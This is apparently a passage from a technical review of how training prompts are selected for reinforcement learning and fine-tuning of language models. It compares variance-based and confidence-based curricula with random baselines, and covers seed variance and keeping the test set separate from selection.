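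The instruction-following experiments in *p1* show the same problem on a small scale. Gao and colleagues trained system prompts on smaller and smaller subsets of 64 questions, each chosen for high corrected variance, and tested the results on IFBench, a benchmark of precise formatting instructions:

| Training questions | Gain in training reward | IFBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (all) | 0.15 | 39.5% |
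| 16 | 0.18 | 37.4% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 35.7% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 35.4% |

Accuracy was 35.0% before training. As the training set became more selective, the training reward looked better, but the model learned less that was useful elsewhere.

The simplest remedy is to draw part of each batch at random, as Goldilocks does. How well this works depends on the size of the dataset. With 17,000 prompts and batches of 128, a random share of 20% is about 26 prompts per step, so each prompt is drawn at random about once every 660 steps. In a run of a few hundred steps, most misjudged prompts would never be drawn this way.

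*Manifold Bandits* directs exploration towards neglected prompts. It groups problems into a tree according to the policy's internal representations and picks a branch at each level by Thompson sampling. The longer a prompt goes unvisited, the more uncertain its estimate becomes, until a random draw is high enough for it to be selected. Results for similar problems also change the estimate for their branch. In the experiments, the method matched the training signal of a difficulty-only sampler while choosing more of the rare problems. It did well on the science questions but worse on several of the English maths benchmarks, and no sampler was best on every test.

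Replay, or training again on earlier prompts, can help or hurt. Replaying a random sample of old prompts shows whether the policy has forgotten them and updates their estimated pass rates. Replaying only prompts with pass rates near 50% avoids the need to search for new ones, but it narrows the data further. In the LILO experiments, replaying stored high-variance questions led to overfitting for this reason.

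### Starting with confident prompts when there is no checker

The advice to train where the policy is uncertain assumes a reliable way to tell which responses are right. Cai and Sugiyama (2026), in *VI-CuRL*, study training without a checker, where the reward comes from the policy itself. For example, a response gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority of the group. In this setting, they recommend starting with the prompts on which the policy is most confident.

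Suppose the policy gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 45% of the time. In a large group of responses, the mistake will almost certainly be the most common answer, so majority voting will reward it and the update will make it more common. The variance of this reward is just under 0.25, the maximum, so a criterion based on variance would rank the problem near the top. If 90% of the responses to another problem agree, the variance is only 0.09, but the most common answer is more likely to be right.

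Noise also limits how far a step can safely go. If the average update has squared length S, the scatter around it is N, and the curvature of the objective is at most c, a step of size η improves the objective by at least

$$\eta\left[\,S - \tfrac{\eta c}{2}\,(S+N)\right]$$

With ηc = 0.1, a set of prompts with S = 1 and N = 30 gives a bracketed value of −0.55, so the step may do damage. A set with S = 0.25 and N = 2 has a quarter of the squared signal but much less scatter, and its bracketed value is +0.14. A smaller learning rate would also help with scatter, but not with votes for wrong answers.

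VI-CuRL measures confidence from the entropy of the policy's next-token predictions, averaged over each response. It starts by training on roughly the most confident 20% of each batch and gradually raises this share to 100%. Cai and Sugiyama report that this stabilised training with majority-vote and entropy-based rewards, where training often collapsed without the method. It doesn't reduce the number of rollouts, because it needs the responses to measure confidence.

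Their explanation for the stability is that the kept prompts have less noisy gradients. When the method kept 20% of the prompts, the variance per prompt was 20% to 45% lower than for the full batch, but averaging over a fifth as many prompts adds noise. In their own formula, the variance of the update is the variance per prompt divided by the share kept, plus a term for dropping prompts. Dividing 0.55 and 0.80 by 0.2 gives 2.75 and 4, so the update's variance would be about three to four times that of a full-batch update. More reliable votes are a better explanation, and they fit with the kept prompts having higher pass rates than the dropped ones.

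However, a model can be confident in a wrong answer. If most of its responses to a prompt repeat the same mistake, the majority vote reinforces it, and starting with confident prompts makes this happen sooner. Checking a small sample of the confident answers by hand would show how common such cases are.

### Testing a selection claim

The most important comparison is with random choice from the same pool, which is a strong baseline because it keeps the original mix of examples. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) compared five difficulty scores with random choice for supervised fine-tuning, where models learn from written answers instead of rewards. They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice datasets, using between 1% and 75% of the data. Random choice often matched or beat all five scores.

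They attribute this to coverage. They grouped the examples into clusters and measured how far the mix of clusters in each subset differed from the mix in the full dataset. The correlation between this difference and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90. Part of the correlation probably reflects subset size, because the calculation pools subsets of all sizes, and a larger subset resembles the full dataset more closely and trains a better model.

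Pandia and colleagues also tried picking one example from each cluster. On the three narrow datasets, this worked about as well as random choice. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied dataset, it did better on some tests but not others. Models trained on 5% of the data scored 62.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 61.2% for random choice, but 31.8% on a programming test, compared with 36.5%. Choosing examples by difficulty score could work much worse than random choice for the smallest subsets. With 1% of the data, a model trained on examples chosen by one of these scores got 7.5% on a set of reasoning problems, compared with 47.4% for random choice.

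These results don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where random selection wastes more compute because some prompts produce no update. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports a similar result for DPO, which is closer to this setting.

The selection method and the random baseline also need the same budget of rollouts and hours, including the rollouts that selection discards. The baseline can use its budget for longer training or larger groups.

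A single run of each method is rarely enough to compare them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between datasets. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. A subset they had chosen by the structure of its reasoning was also no better than a random subset of the same size.

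To detect a true difference Δ between two methods nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{3.24\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos, with σ = 4.4, a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 runs per method. Many reinforcement learning results vary less. METIS led uniform sampling by 1.2 points, and if both methods have a standard deviation of one point, confirming that lead would take about 15 runs each. The published comparison used three.

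In a later reinforcement learning stage, Kirouane and Petrocheilos also trained a control with random rewards. The share of answers that ignored the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5% with real rewards and hardly changed with random ones, so the improvement came from the feedback and not just from further training. A similar control for selection is to shuffle the scores among the prompts and train on those with the highest shuffled scores. If this works as well as training on the prompts with the highest original scores, the scores did not help select better prompts.

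Finally, the test task must play no part in the selection. This matters most for methods that select data to match a target. One version of the sampler in *Manifold Bandits* favours training problems whose internal representations resemble those of a chosen benchmark. The model never trains on the benchmark's questions, but they still influence which problems it trains on, so the paper recommends using a development set as the target and keeping the final test separate. The validation problems in GradAlign must also be kept separate from the final test.
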